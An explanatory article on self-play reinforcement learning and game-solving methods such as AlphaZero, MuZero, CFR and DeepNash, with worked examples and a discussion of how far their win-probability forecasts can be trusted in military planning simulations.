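# Strategy-simulation AI and the reliability of its predictions

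## What a strategy simulation forecasts

Strategy-simulation AI programs learn to plan by playing a simulated contest many times, usually against copies of themselves. Researchers built the best-known ones for board games and video games. Several military research teams now want to apply related methods to real plans. A military staff would describe its situation, and the program would return a plan, an estimate of its chance of success, and a prediction of what the other side will do. The ideas behind these programs come mostly from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, and from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error.

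A player is anyone whose choices affect the outcome, such as a commander, a firm or someone at a poker table. The simulator is the program in which the players act, and it encodes the rules, the possible actions and their consequences. Each outcome gives every player a number called the payoff, which training is meant to increase. Reinforcement-learning researchers usually call it the reward. An agent is a player that learns. Its policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation, and the rule may assign probabilities to several actions. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as training in which an agent interacts with copies or past versions of itself. Self-play needs no human opponents or records of past campaigns, and the opposition improves as the agent does.

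### A game small enough to solve by hand

An attacker can go North or South. A defender has enough troops to guard only one of the two. Both choose without seeing the other's choice, and the attacker's chance of success depends on the pair:

| | Defender guards North | Defender guards South |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker goes North | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Attacker goes South | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Each number in the table is the attacker's payoff. The game is zero-sum, meaning one side gains whatever the other loses, so the defender's payoff is the same number with a minus sign.

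The attacker's chance of success is highest, at 0.9, when going North with the road unguarded. But a defender who expects the attacker to go North will guard it, and the chance drops to 0.2. An attacker who always goes South can count on only 0.3. A defender who always guards one place invites an attack on the other, so no pair of fixed choices is stable.

Both sides do better by randomising. Let p be the probability that the attacker goes North. If the defender guards North, the attack succeeds with probability 0.2p + 0.6(1 − p), which is 0.6 − 0.4p. If the defender guards South, it succeeds with probability 0.9p + 0.3(1 − p), which is 0.3 + 0.6p. A defender who knows p will choose the option with the lower probability, so the attacker wants that lower probability to be as high as possible. The first probability falls as p rises and the second increases, so the lower of the two is highest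 where they are equal. Setting 0.6 − 0.4p = 0.3 + 0.6p gives p = 0.3 and a success probability of 0.48.

The defender can run the same calculation. If it guards the North with probability q, an attack in the North succeeds with probability 0.9 − 0.7q and an attack in the South with probability 0.3 + 0.3q. The two probabilities are equal at q = 0.6, where both are again 0.48.

The attacker goes North 30% of the time, the defender guards North 60% of the time, and neither can gain by changing policy alone. This pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium ("equilibrium" from here on). Each policy is a best response to the other, meaning that no other policy does better against that fixed opponent. The value of the game is 0.48.

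Against a defender who guards North 60% of the time, attacks on North and South both succeed with probability 0.48, so any mixture of the two does equally well. The attacker's 30% still matters because the defender could exploit a different mixture. If the attacker chose by tossing a fair coin, the defender could always guard North and hold the attack's chance of success to 0.4.

Zero-sum games, where the players' payoffs cancel out, are a special case. In a general-sum game, both sides can gain or both can lose, as in most real conflicts. Zhang and colleagues use the example of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two suspects each choose to confess or to lie. If both lie they serve 2 years each, and if both confess they serve 7 each. If only one confesses, the confessor serves 1 year and the other serves 8. Confessing shortens a suspect's own sentence whatever the other does, so the equilibrium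 is for both to confess and serve 7 years, even though both would serve only 2 if they lied. A stable equilibrium can therefore be bad for every player. General-sum games may also have several equilibria, and finding one is then not enough to predict what the players will do.

### Advice, odds and a prediction of the enemy

A planner may want a strategy simulation to recommend an action, estimate the probability of success, or forecast the other side's behaviour. In the North/South game, the recommendation is to go North with probability 0.3. A commander who attacks only once would follow it by drawing lots at those odds and keeping the result secret. The probability of success is 0.48, and the forecast is that the defender guards North 60% of the time.

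These forecasts are partly independent of one another. An attacker who chooses at random, North with probability 0.3 and South with probability 0.7, succeeds with probability 0.48 whatever the defender does. If the defender always guards North, the probability of success is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.48, and if the defender always guards South, it is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.48. The forecast of the probability of success would therefore be right even if the forecast of the defender's behaviour were completely wrong.

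Now suppose that the commander dislikes drawing lots and simply goes North, since North and South have the same forecast success probability of 0.48. That forecast now depends entirely on the defender guarding North 60% of the time. If the defender guards North 90% of the time, the attack succeeds with probability 0.27. If the defender guards it 30% of the time, the probability is 0.69. In the 30% case, the original recommendation to draw lots was also poor, since it yields only 0.48. Equilibrium play in a zero-sum game protects a player against the strongest opponent, but it doesn't take advantage of a weaker opponent's mistakes.

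### The conditions behind a forecast

Every output of this kind is conditional. It holds if:

1. the simulator's rules match the world;
2. its payoffs match the players' real goals;
3. the other players act like the learned policies;
4. the value estimate, the agent's prediction of the final payoff or win probability from a given situation, is accurate.

Any of the four can fail while the other three hold, and the damage differs from case to case.

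The simulator's rules may be wrong. If its builders overrated the open northern road, and the attacker's real chance there is 0.7 rather than the table's 0.9, a defender who guards South holds the 30/70 attacker to 0.42. More training would not have exposed the mistake, because all the training takes place inside the simulator. Such errors can be very simple. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues, 2026) describes a small synthetic benchmark for military plans in which the program stored one scenario setting but never used it. A test of how much that setting mattered showed a change of exactly zero, which revealed the bug.

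A mistake about payoffs can be harder to spot. Suppose an attacker would lose so many troops in the North that it values a success there half as much as one in the South. The defender knows this but cares only about stopping the attack. The simulator, however, is set up with equal payoffs for both successes. In equilibrium, each side chooses its odds to make the other indifferent between its options, so the defender's odds depend on the attacker's payoffs. With the corrected payoffs, the defender guards North about 23% of the time. The attacker still chooses North 30% of the time, and the chance of success is still 0.48. The simulator's recommendation and probability of success are therefore correct, but its forecast of how often the defender guards North is off by 37 percentage points.

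A plan's win rate depends on the opponent outside toy games as well. Vidra and colleagues took 50 synthetic scenarios, held the plan of one side (Blue) fixed in each, and varied only how the other side (Red) chose its reply. Blue won 92% of the time in a stylised combat check when Red made a single random reply, and 82% when Red drew eight replies and kept the highest-scoring one. The first author works for a vendor, the combat check is not a validated model of war, and none of the policies was trained, so neither percentage is very informative by itself. The ten-point gap is still instructive because Blue's plans were identical in both tests, which shows that a plan's win rate is meaningful only for a specified opponent.

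The value estimate can be wrong even when the rules, the goals and the opponents are all correct. In a game with four outcomes, anyone can compute the value of 0.48 exactly. Larger games have too many situations to list, and Zhang and colleagues note that computing an equilibrium is generally intractable in complex ones, so the agent has to rely on a learned approximation. It might return 0.60 when the true value is 0.48. The agent could still choose well while being badly wrong about its chances, because estimates that are too high by 0.12 for every option still rank the options correctly.

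### From checkers to staff work

Self-play is nearly as old as machine learning. Arthur Samuel, the IBM computer scientist who coined the term "machine learning" in 1959, wrote a checkers program that improved by playing against itself. Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, first trained a backgammon program on 400 games in which he had played both sides. His next program, TD-Gammon (1992), learned from its own games and reached the level of a world-class tournament player. DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) started with only the rules and mastered chess, shogi and Go by combining self-play with search, which means looking ahead through possible moves and replies before choosing. DeepMind's AlphaStar (2019) learned first from human games and then by playing against other versions of itself. It reached Grandmaster level in StarCraft II, a real-time video game in which players cannot see most of what the enemy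 is doing. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent, trained without human demonstrations, that held the top of an online war game's public one-on-one ladder during a two-month deployment.

All of these programs had an advantage that military planners lack, because their simulators and payoffs were correct by construction. A chess program uses the actual rules of chess, and winning is its whole goal, so only its model of the opponent and its value estimates can be wrong. Success in games is therefore good evidence about the learning method, but almost no evidence about whether a simulated battle resembles a real one.

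There is still a reasonable case for applying the method to military simulation. Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues (2022), a German team, point to a weakness in ordinary military simulations. Analysts script the enemy, and scripted enemies seldom behave quite as expected, so disruptive outcomes rarely occur. An agent that learns its own tactics might find an attack that the analysts didn't think to script.

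In most systems built so far, only one side learns, so they stop short of self-play. In the German work that followed, Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Military Decision Support*, set learning agents against an opponent that strictly follows its plan. In *Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool*, a project for Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, Chance, Pender and colleagues trained a Red force to find the most damaging replies to a Blue plan. In a simulated air mission, the trained Red won 91% of its campaigns, compared with 27% for a course of action that a human user had defined.

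The 91% describes Red's prospects against that particular Blue, which did not learn to counter Red's strategy. The matching figure in the North/South game is the 0.9 that an attacker gets against a defender who always guards South, whereas the value of that game is 0.48. Chance and colleagues also concede that a real Red commander might find the agent's risks unacceptable. This is unsurprising, because they rewarded the agent for destroying Blue units and penalized it slightly for taking time, but did not directly penalize it for losing Red's own aircraft, although only surviving units received the victory bonus. The result may be useful to Blue as a warning of what Red could attempt, but using it to predict what Red will do requires evidence that Red's commander has the priorities built into that reward.

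*AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026), from the US Army Cyber Institute, focused on a lower level of command, the leader of a squad of about ten soldiers with a few hours to plan. The friendly squad had to find and destroy an enemy squad in a digital copy of a training village. Only the friendly side learned, on a single desktop computer, with the simulation running at 50 times normal speed. Corbett tried five training set-ups. All finished within the six-hour limit, and the rewards levelled off, which usually means that learning has stopped, but none met the standard for success. In four of the five, the squad averaged zero kills.

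One of those four, which had no extra bonus for exploring, still averaged 8.2 points per episode, more than the 5-point bonus for wiping out the enemy. The only entry in its reward table that gives points without a kill is a tiny bonus for each move closer to the enemy, so the squad must have earned its points by approaching. Corbett attributes this to early convergence on locally good paths and thinks this kind of learning is unlikely to be enough by itself in the time available. Corbett's proposed solution, still untested, is to start the agent from the leader's own plan.

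Official interest extends beyond these prototypes. In January 2026 the US Department of War announced seven "Pace-Setting Projects". One of them, Agent Network, is for AI agents that support decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another, Ender's Foundry, is for AI-enabled simulation. Many kinds of programs could serve those purposes.

Much of what is now called AI wargaming uses language models, the technology behind chatbots. In November 2025, NATO's Joint Warfare Centre held a wargame experiment that evaluated language models across the jobs a professional wargame involves, according to the centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025). Thunderforge, an American project for theatre-level planning, also relies on them, as Corbett notes. A language model that plays a general has learned the part mostly from a great deal of human writing rather than through self-play, and it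 produces what a general might plausibly say or order. Some systems combine the two approaches, but a percentage from a language model alone, unlike the 0.48 in the North/South game, does not normally come from solving a game. Anyone who doubts an entry in that game's table can change it and work out the new value.

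## How self-play turns simulated games into forecasts

Unlike the North/South game, chess is far too large to solve by hand. A program that learns chess by self-play has to estimate a position's value from the results of its own games, which limits what the estimate can mean.

### One training cycle of AlphaZero

AlphaZero combines a neural network, a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, with a tree search. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a version in which the network takes a position and returns a probability p(a) for each move a and a value estimate v, which runs from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. If draws are impossible, the corresponding win probability is (1 + v)/2, so v = 0.4 means a 70% chance of winning.

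Training repeats a cycle:

1. The network proposes moves for the current position and estimates its value.
2. The search looks ahead from that position in 800 short simulations. It returns improved move probabilities π(a), in proportion to how often it visited each move.
3. The program draws a move from π, does the same for the other side, and continues until the game ends. The rules then give the outcome z, which is −1, 0 or +1.
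4. For each position in the game, training adjusts the network so that p moves closer to π and v moves closer to z.

The network starts with random parameters, so its first games are random too. The updated network then plays the next games. The chess run took nine hours, during which 5,000 specialised chips generated 44 million games.

Step 4 minimises a loss function, a number that measures how wrong the network is:

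l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² is the squared error of the value estimate. The sum runs over all moves a and, with its minus sign, is smallest when p equals π. In the last term, θ is the network's parameters, ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares, and c is a small constant. This term keeps the parameters small, which makes the network less likely to memorise chance details of particular games.

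The network thus learns to propose immediately the moves that the search needed 800 simulations to find. The next search starts from these better proposals and can find even better moves.

### A search by hand

Each simulation follows a path of moves and replies until it reaches a position that the search has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates that position, and the search adds the result to the running average of every move on the path. At each step along the way, the search picks the move with the highest score:

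Q(a) + P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a)) × C

Q(a) is the average value found so far for move a, on a scale from 0 to 1. P(a) is the probability that the network gave the move, N(a) is the number of visits to it, and N is the number of visits to all moves from that position. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) uses C = 1.25 + log((N + 19,653)/19,652), with the same constants as AlphaZero in board games. C starts at almost exactly 1.25 and rises to only about 1.29 after 800 visits. The score favours moves that have done well so far, as well as moves that the network rated as probable but the search has rarely visited.

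Suppose that a player has two moves, A and B, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The search has visited each once and found values of 0.5 and 0.6. The next six simulations might go like this:

| Visits to A, B | Average value of A, B | Score of A | Score of B | Move picked | New value found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.50, 0.60 | 1.12 | 0.87 | A | 0.30 |
| 2, 1 | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.92 | B | 0.70 |
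| 2, 2 | 0.40, 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.90 | A | 0.10 |
| 3, 2 | 0.30, 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.93 | B | 0.80 |
| 3, 3 | 0.30, 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.93 | B | 0.70 |
| 3, 4 | 0.30, 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.90 | B | 0.70 |

The network gave A a higher probability than B, but deeper simulations reveal that the opponent has a strong reply to A. The search ends with three visits to A and five to B, so π is 0.375 for A and 0.625 for B. Training then moves the network's probabilities from 0.7 and 0.3 towards those figures. If they match π exactly, the middle term of the loss falls from 0.89 to 0.66, the lowest it can be for this π.

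Older chess programs assume the best move for each side at every step, so one badly misjudged position can decide the result of the whole search. Silver and colleagues argue that such errors tend to cancel in AlphaZero because it averages its evaluations of many positions. This works when some evaluations are too high and others too low, but if the network overrates a whole type of position, the average will be too high as well.

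### What the value estimate means

Suppose ten very similar positions come up in training, and the player to move wins six of the games and loses four. The network has to give all ten roughly the same v. The total squared error is 6(1 − v)² + 4(1 + v)², which is smallest at v = 0.2, the average of the ten outcomes. That corresponds to a win probability of 60%.

v estimates the expected outcome when both sides play the program's own current policies inside this simulator. The loss function includes no other opponent. A 60% estimate can be exactly right for self-play while the true chance of winning is 90% against a beginner, or 20% against someone who has found a weakness in the program's play.

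AlphaZero's value estimates apply to the policy it currently uses in training, which is somewhat more erratic than the one it uses in matches. In training games, it picks moves at random in proportion to how often its search visited them, and it adds noise to the network's move probabilities so that it tries unfamiliar moves. In matches, it plays the most-visited move.

### Learning the rules as well

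AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game to work out the position after each move, list the legal moves and recognise the end of a game. The search in MuZero, which Schrittwieser and colleagues built, uses a learned model for all three tasks instead. One part of the model turns the observed board into a list of numbers called a hidden state. Another takes a hidden state and a possible move, and returns the next hidden state and any immediate payoff. A third takes a hidden state and returns p and v, the same outputs as AlphaZero's network.

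To train the model, MuZero takes a position from a recorded game and feeds in the next five moves the players made. After each move, the model predicts the move probabilities that the search produced, the eventual outcome, and the immediate payoff, and MuZero compares these predictions with the record. In Atari video games, which give points during play, the outcome target is a shorter-range estimate. The loss adds up the errors over the steps and includes the same penalty on large parameters.

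This loss doesn't require the hidden state to resemble a board. The model may discard anything that doesn't help it predict payoffs and the program's own choices. A military planner therefore could not check a MuZero-style forecast by comparing the hidden state with a map. Training with this loss was enough for MuZero to slightly exceed AlphaZero's strength in Go, but the model's accuracy needs separate tests, which the next section covers.

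MuZero still needs an environment to play in. The real game supplied its legal moves at the start of each search and the outcomes of its training games. A military version would have to get these from a simulator, so it would learn the simulator's errors along with its rules. Real campaigns also involve chance and hidden information. The published model is deterministic, meaning that a move from a given state always leads to the same next state, and the method doesn't directly address games with hidden information, such as poker.

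### Hidden information and regret

In chess, the value of a position doesn't depend on how the players reached it. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) explains that when information is hidden, the value of a decision also depends on what the players did earlier and what they would have done in other circumstances, because both affect what an opponent can infer. For example, a big bet with a strong poker hand earns more if the player is known to bluff. Picking the move with the highest value is also not enough in these games. In the North/South equilibrium, both roads have the same value, but the attacker still needs to choose between them with the 30/70 mixture.

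Simple self-play can fail badly here by cycling. If the defender always guards North, the attacker learns to go South. The defender then learns to guard South, the attacker switches to North, and the defender returns to guarding North. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, note that such training can end with a policy of the highest possible exploitability. Exploitability is how far a policy's result falls below the equilibrium value when the opponent plays the best response to it.

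Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) avoids this problem by tracking a player's regret for each action. Regret is the payoff the action would have earned minus the payoff the player actually got, summed over all rounds. In the next round, the player chooses among the actions with positive regret, each with probability proportional to its regret.

In the North/South game, both sides start by choosing North or South with equal probability, and the attack succeeds with probability 0.50. Always attacking North would have given 0.55 and always attacking South 0.45, so the attacker's regrets are +0.05 for North and −0.05 for South, and it attacks North for certain in round two. By the same calculation, the defender guards North for certain, so the attack succeeds with probability only 0.2, whereas attacking South would have given 0.6. The attacker's total regrets are now 0.05 for North and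 0.35 for South, so it attacks North with probability 12.5% in round three and zero in round four.

None of these policies is close to the equilibrium's 30%, but the average over all rounds approaches 30% as play continues. To see why, suppose that the attacker's average success over many rounds was u, and that neither side's average regret exceeds a small number ε. The attacker's best fixed choice would then have averaged at most u + ε against the defender's series of policies, which equals its payoff against the defender's average policy. Likewise, no fixed choice by the defender could have held the attacker's average policy below u − ε. If both sides play their average policies, neither can gain more than 2ε by switching. This result covers only the average policies, so the latest ones may keep swinging.

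In longer games, a player often can't distinguish between several situations, such as the different hands an opponent might hold. An information set is a group of situations that look identical to the player. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced a method that keeps separate regrets for each information set. It weights each regret by the probability that chance and the opponent's actions would have led to that information set if the player had been trying to reach it. The paper proves that the sum of the positive parts of these regrets is at least as large as the regret for the whole game, so reducing each one separately is enough to limit the whole game's regret.

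Zinkevich and colleagues tested CFR on a two-player form of Texas hold'em poker. The full game has about 9 × 10¹⁷ states, so they grouped similar hands together and solved a simplified game with 1.65 × 10¹² states. Two billion rounds of CFR took less than 14 days on four processors. Within the simplified game, a perfect opponent could win only 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand from the resulting policy, whereas a player who always folds loses 750 thousandths. This exploitability figure, like a value estimate, describes play only in the game the program solved, and Zinkevich and colleagues caution that a strategy from outside the simplified game might still exploit the policy.

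### DeepNash

CFR in its original form stores a table of numbers covering every information set. This is infeasible for Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and the game tree has about 10⁵³⁵ nodes. A neural network can replace the table, but averaging is then awkward because the program must either store every past network or train another one to imitate their average, which adds error.

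*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepNash, a Stratego agent built at DeepMind, whose learning rule is designed to make the latest policy converge. The rule starts with a reference policy and changes the payoffs. A player who takes action a loses η log(π(a)/π_ref(a)), where π(a) is the player's probability of taking that action, π_ref(a) is the reference probability, and η sets the size of the adjustment. The other player gains the same amount, so the game stays zero-sum. Choosing an action more often than the reference does now lowers the player's payoff, which damps the cycling. Both players learn in this altered game until their policies settle. Those policies become the new reference, and the process repeats.

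Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, in which two players each show a coin and one wins if the coins match. In equilibrium, both show heads half the time. With a reference policy of 99.9% heads and η = 0.2, the first settled policies are 89.6% heads for one player and 26.3% for the other. These policies are still far from equilibrium, but Perolat and colleagues proved that the series of settled policies converges to the equilibrium of the original game.

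DeepNash applies the rule with a neural network and uses no search. In April 2022 it won 42 of 50 ranked matches against strong human players on the online platform Gravon. In one match it had lost more valuable pieces but had far more information about its opponent's army. Its value estimate was 0.403, which means a win probability of about 70%. It won, but one game can't confirm that probability. The estimate came from games between copies of DeepNash, while the opponent in this match was a person.

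Sokota and colleagues later returned to using search in Ataraxos, a Stratego program that cost a few thousand dollars to train. A separate network guesses the opponent's hidden pieces, and the search tests moves against samples of those guesses. Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. The guessing network learned from Ataraxos's own games, so its guesses are based on the assumption that the opponent sets up and moves pieces much as Ataraxos does. That assumption evidently did little harm against Niemeijer, but it would be more worrying in a forecast of an enemy who behaves differently from the program.

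### Training against the current self or past selves

One remedy for the cycle in the North/South game is to train against past versions as well as the current one. An attacker who faces a mixture of old defenders can't succeed merely by countering the latest one. Fictitious play, a method from 1951, computes a best response to the average of all past policies, and its average policy converges in two-player zero-sum games. DeepMind instead used one version of its network at a time. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, generated its games with the best version so far, and replaced that version only when a new one won 55% of their games. AlphaZero always uses its latest network. A later section covers more recent systems that train whole leagues of opponents.

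In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, Patwa (2026) compared three kinds of training opponent in a card game where four players race to get rid of their cards. Agents trained for 320,000 games against their current selves, a pool that included up to 20 saved past versions, or a scripted player called Smart. For each entry below, Patwa then ran 1,000 test games against three copies of a scripted opponent, so an agent of equal strength would win 25%. PPO is a standard method that makes actions more likely when they turn out better than expected. Monte Carlo Q learns to predict the final score after each action and picks the action with the highest prediction.

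| Method and training opponent | Wins against Random | Wins against Greedy | Wins against Smart |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, current self | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| PPO, past versions | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| PPO, Smart only | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |
| Monte Carlo Q, current self | 80.5% | 50.2% | 32.5% |
| Monte Carlo Q, past versions | 75.4% | 44.1% | 28.8% |
| Monte Carlo Q, Smart only | 77.9% | 46.7% | 29.9% |

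Training against the current self did best in every column, even against Smart. Patwa suggests that a single scripted opponent keeps leading the agent into the same few situations, and that training against old versions wastes time on mistakes the agent has already learned to exploit.

The evidence against training with past versions is fairly weak. The first two PPO agents' results against Smart differed by 2.9 percentage points, but with 1,000 games per test, that gap has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Each result also comes from one training run, and another run could differ by more than that. Current self-play collected training examples from all four seats and Smart-only training from just one, so current self-play got roughly four times as much data from the same number of games. Finally, past versions are supposed to protect an agent from opponents that search for its weaknesses,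 but all three test opponents were fixed scripts that don't do this.

### What the proofs cover

CFR's Nash guarantee applies to finite two-player zero-sum games in which players remember everything they have seen and done. It concerns the average policy and assumes that the program stores exact regrets for every information set. With more than two players or payoffs that don't sum to zero, CFR in general approximates only a coarse correlated equilibrium, as *GPU-Accelerated Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2024) notes. Under this weaker condition, no player gains by committing in advance to one fixed action. The Nash guarantee therefore doesn't cover Big 2, which has four players.

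Even where the theorem applies, its bound can be too loose to be useful. The bound on average regret is Δ|I|√|A|/√T, where Δ is the range of payoffs, |I| the number of the player's information sets, |A| the largest number of actions at any of them, and T the number of rounds. Halving the bound therefore takes four times as many rounds. For the simplified poker game after two billion rounds, this bound is over a thousand times the range of payoffs. Zinkevich and colleagues have a tighter bound for poker, but the convincing evidence is the exploitability they measured. Newer variants are also faster in practice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the error of one of them, CFR+, shrinks in proportion to 1/T in experiments, compared with the proven rate of 1/√T for the original.

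Results about the latest policy are newer and narrower. *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (Li and Huang, 2026) proves that the latest policy of one regret-matching method converges to a single equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game that fits in a payoff table. Other popular variants fail to converge in a game where each player has only three actions. For games with several moves, the paper reports only experiments on two very small forms of poker. The type of search AlphaZero uses is guaranteed to approach the correct value in zero-sum games as the number of simulations grows without limit. AlphaZero stops at 800 simulations, and the guarantee doesn't cover the training of its network.

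Large systems drop most of these assumptions and often do well anyway. Rudolph and colleagues built tools to compute exact exploitability in five games with millions of information sets, then carried out 7,000 training runs. Methods derived from CFR and fictitious play, and the learning rule behind DeepNash, did no better than well-tuned general-purpose methods such as PPO. Two of the researchers had helped invent one of the general-purpose methods, but the team published every run. The agent in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* also learned by plain self-play. Its developers found that a moving average of the network's parameters consistently played better than the latest parameters. This resembles CFR's averaging, but CFR averages policies rather than parameters, so its proof doesn't cover this case.

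Exact exploitability cannot feasibly be computed for the largest games. Perolat and colleagues say that even estimating a best response during training is intractable in Stratego, so the evidence that DeepNash plays close to an equilibrium comes from its results against people and other programs.

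## How accurate the estimated win probabilities are

DeepNash won 42 of 50 matches, which is good evidence that it plays Stratego well. But a program can play well and still estimate its chances badly, so this record is no evidence that a 70% estimate for one of those matches was accurate. Researchers check such estimates by comparing many of them with the actual results.

### Scoring a forecast

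A forecaster is well calibrated if the events it rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Expected calibration error is a common measure of miscalibration. Forecasts of similar size are grouped, and the error is the average gap between each group's mean forecast and its observed frequency, with more weight on larger groups.

A program can be perfectly calibrated and still be unable to tell a good plan from a bad one. If attackers win half of all games, for example, a program that answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated. The Brier score and log loss measure both calibration and the ability to tell good plans from bad, and lower values are better. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Log loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the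 forecaster gave to what actually happened.

| Forecast of success | Outcome | Squared error | −ln(p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Success | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 80% | Success | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 60% | Success | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| 60% | Failure | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 30% | Failure | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| **Average** | | **0.13** | **0.42** |

Answering 50% every time would give a Brier score of 0.25 and a log loss of 0.69, so these five forecasts contain some information. The two scores differ mostly in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. If the failed 60% forecast had been 99%, its squared error would have been 0.98 and its log loss 4.61. At 100%, its squared error would have been 1 and its log loss infinite. Under both scores, a forecaster who believes the chance is 60% expects to do best by stating 60%.

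Without draws, the value term in AlphaZero's loss function, (z − v)², is exactly four times the Brier score of the matching win probability, because values run from −1 to 1 and probabilities from 0 to 1. Training therefore pushes the value estimates towards calibration, but only on the program's games against itself. The same was true of AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero's predecessor. *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017) describes how DeepMind fitted AlphaGo's value network to 30 million positions from separate games between its policy and a copy of that policy.

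### Measured errors

In *The Predictive–Optimization Gap in GuanDan Self-Play*, Zou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested a program that predicts the winner in GuanDan, a card game between two teams of two. A match lasts about 12 rounds, and each round moves a team up by one to three levels. The predictor is a simple statistical model, separate from the agent's own value estimates, that uses 27 publicly known facts between rounds, such as the teams' levels. On 390 matches not used in training, its Brier score was 0.205 and its log loss 0.595. Its expected calibration error was 0.051, meaning its forecasts differed from the observed win rates by about five percentage points on average. The largest gaps were among the highest forecasts, which had few examples.

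All of those matches came from one policy playing against itself. The five-point error therefore applies to predictions about familiar players, and it could be larger for matches between people. Only real outcomes can show whether a program's forecasts hold for real operations.

Value estimates can be checked more strictly in games small enough for a computer to solve completely, because every position is then known to be a win, loss or draw under perfect play. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, trained AlphaZero on Tic-Tac-Toe and compared its value estimates with the truth in every legal position. The agent quickly learned to play optimally, but some of its estimates had squared errors above 3.5, out of a possible 4. For a forced win, an error that large means an estimate below −0.87, where −1 is a certain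 loss.

The errors were largest in positions the agent had rarely or never visited in training. In some positions, the network's move probabilities favoured the winning move while its value estimate predicted a loss. AlphaZero's loss function allows this because it scores the two outputs separately. Grupen and colleagues point out that search hides the problem, since the agent can still play perfectly. They changed the training so that the agent sometimes chose moves by value alone, and they added rotated and mirrored versions of positions when the agent's value estimates for them differed. Across three small games, these changes cut the average value error by up to 55%.

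*The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer, 2026) compared AlphaZero's estimates with those of perfect solvers in Connect Four and 7×7 Hex. AlphaZero was less accurate than a much simpler method that does no tree search in training and updates its estimate for each position from the best value one move ahead. Part of the difference may be because AlphaZero learns the average result of its own training games, including their exploratory mistakes, while the simpler method aims to learn the result of best play. But the simpler method's values also made an existing AlphaZero-style program stronger in Othello and 9×9 Go when they replaced the program's own values in its search.

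*Impartial Games* (2022) describes a worse failure in Nim, a game in which players take turns removing objects from heaps. A short formula identifies every winning position. With seven heaps, AlphaZero's value network predicted the winner barely better than chance, even as its training loss kept falling and the agents' Elo ratings, which measured their results against one another, kept rising. A developer watching only those two measures would have thought training was going well.

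### Plans the agent would never choose

The Tic-Tac-Toe result points to the main difficulty for planners. People often write plans that the agent would never choose, so it has little or no training data about where those plans lead. If a plan consists of five choices that the agent would each make 2% of the time, the whole sequence would come up about once in 312 million games, and AlphaZero's entire chess training run had 44 million. The agent therefore has to estimate the value of the plan's final position by extrapolating from other positions.

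The estimate also assumes that the agent takes over from that point. It does not account for the different, perhaps less skilful, decisions a human staff would make.

Instead of relying on the value estimate, analysts can make the agent follow the human plan in 1,000 simulated games and count the wins. The sampling error would be only about 1.6 percentage points. However, the simulated enemy has never faced such a plan either, and it may respond badly. For example, the Go program KataGo kept estimating a high probability of winning while it lost to opponents of a kind it had not met in training.

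*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured how fast the predictions of MuZero's learned model get worse as behaviour moves away from the training data. The researchers trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, where the player balances a pole on a moving cart, 30 on a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. All three are single-player games, so no opponent adds to the errors.

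Each test used a situation from an agent's play and a sequence of possible actions. The error was the absolute difference between the total payoff that the sequence earned in the real game and the total that MuZero's model predicted, with later payoffs weighted slightly less in both totals.

The first test used the agent's own behaviour, which should be the easiest to predict because it produced the training data. The model's errors were close to zero over short sequences but grew steadily with length. The longest sequences had ten actions, or five in Breakout, the same lengths used in MuZero's training. So the model wasn't fully accurate even about the agent it was trained on.

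He and colleagues next tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four actions in the other two games, and ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. The less likely a sequence was, the larger the error, in all three games and throughout training. This pattern seemed to grow stronger as training went on, which they suggest is because the agent's choices become more predictable.

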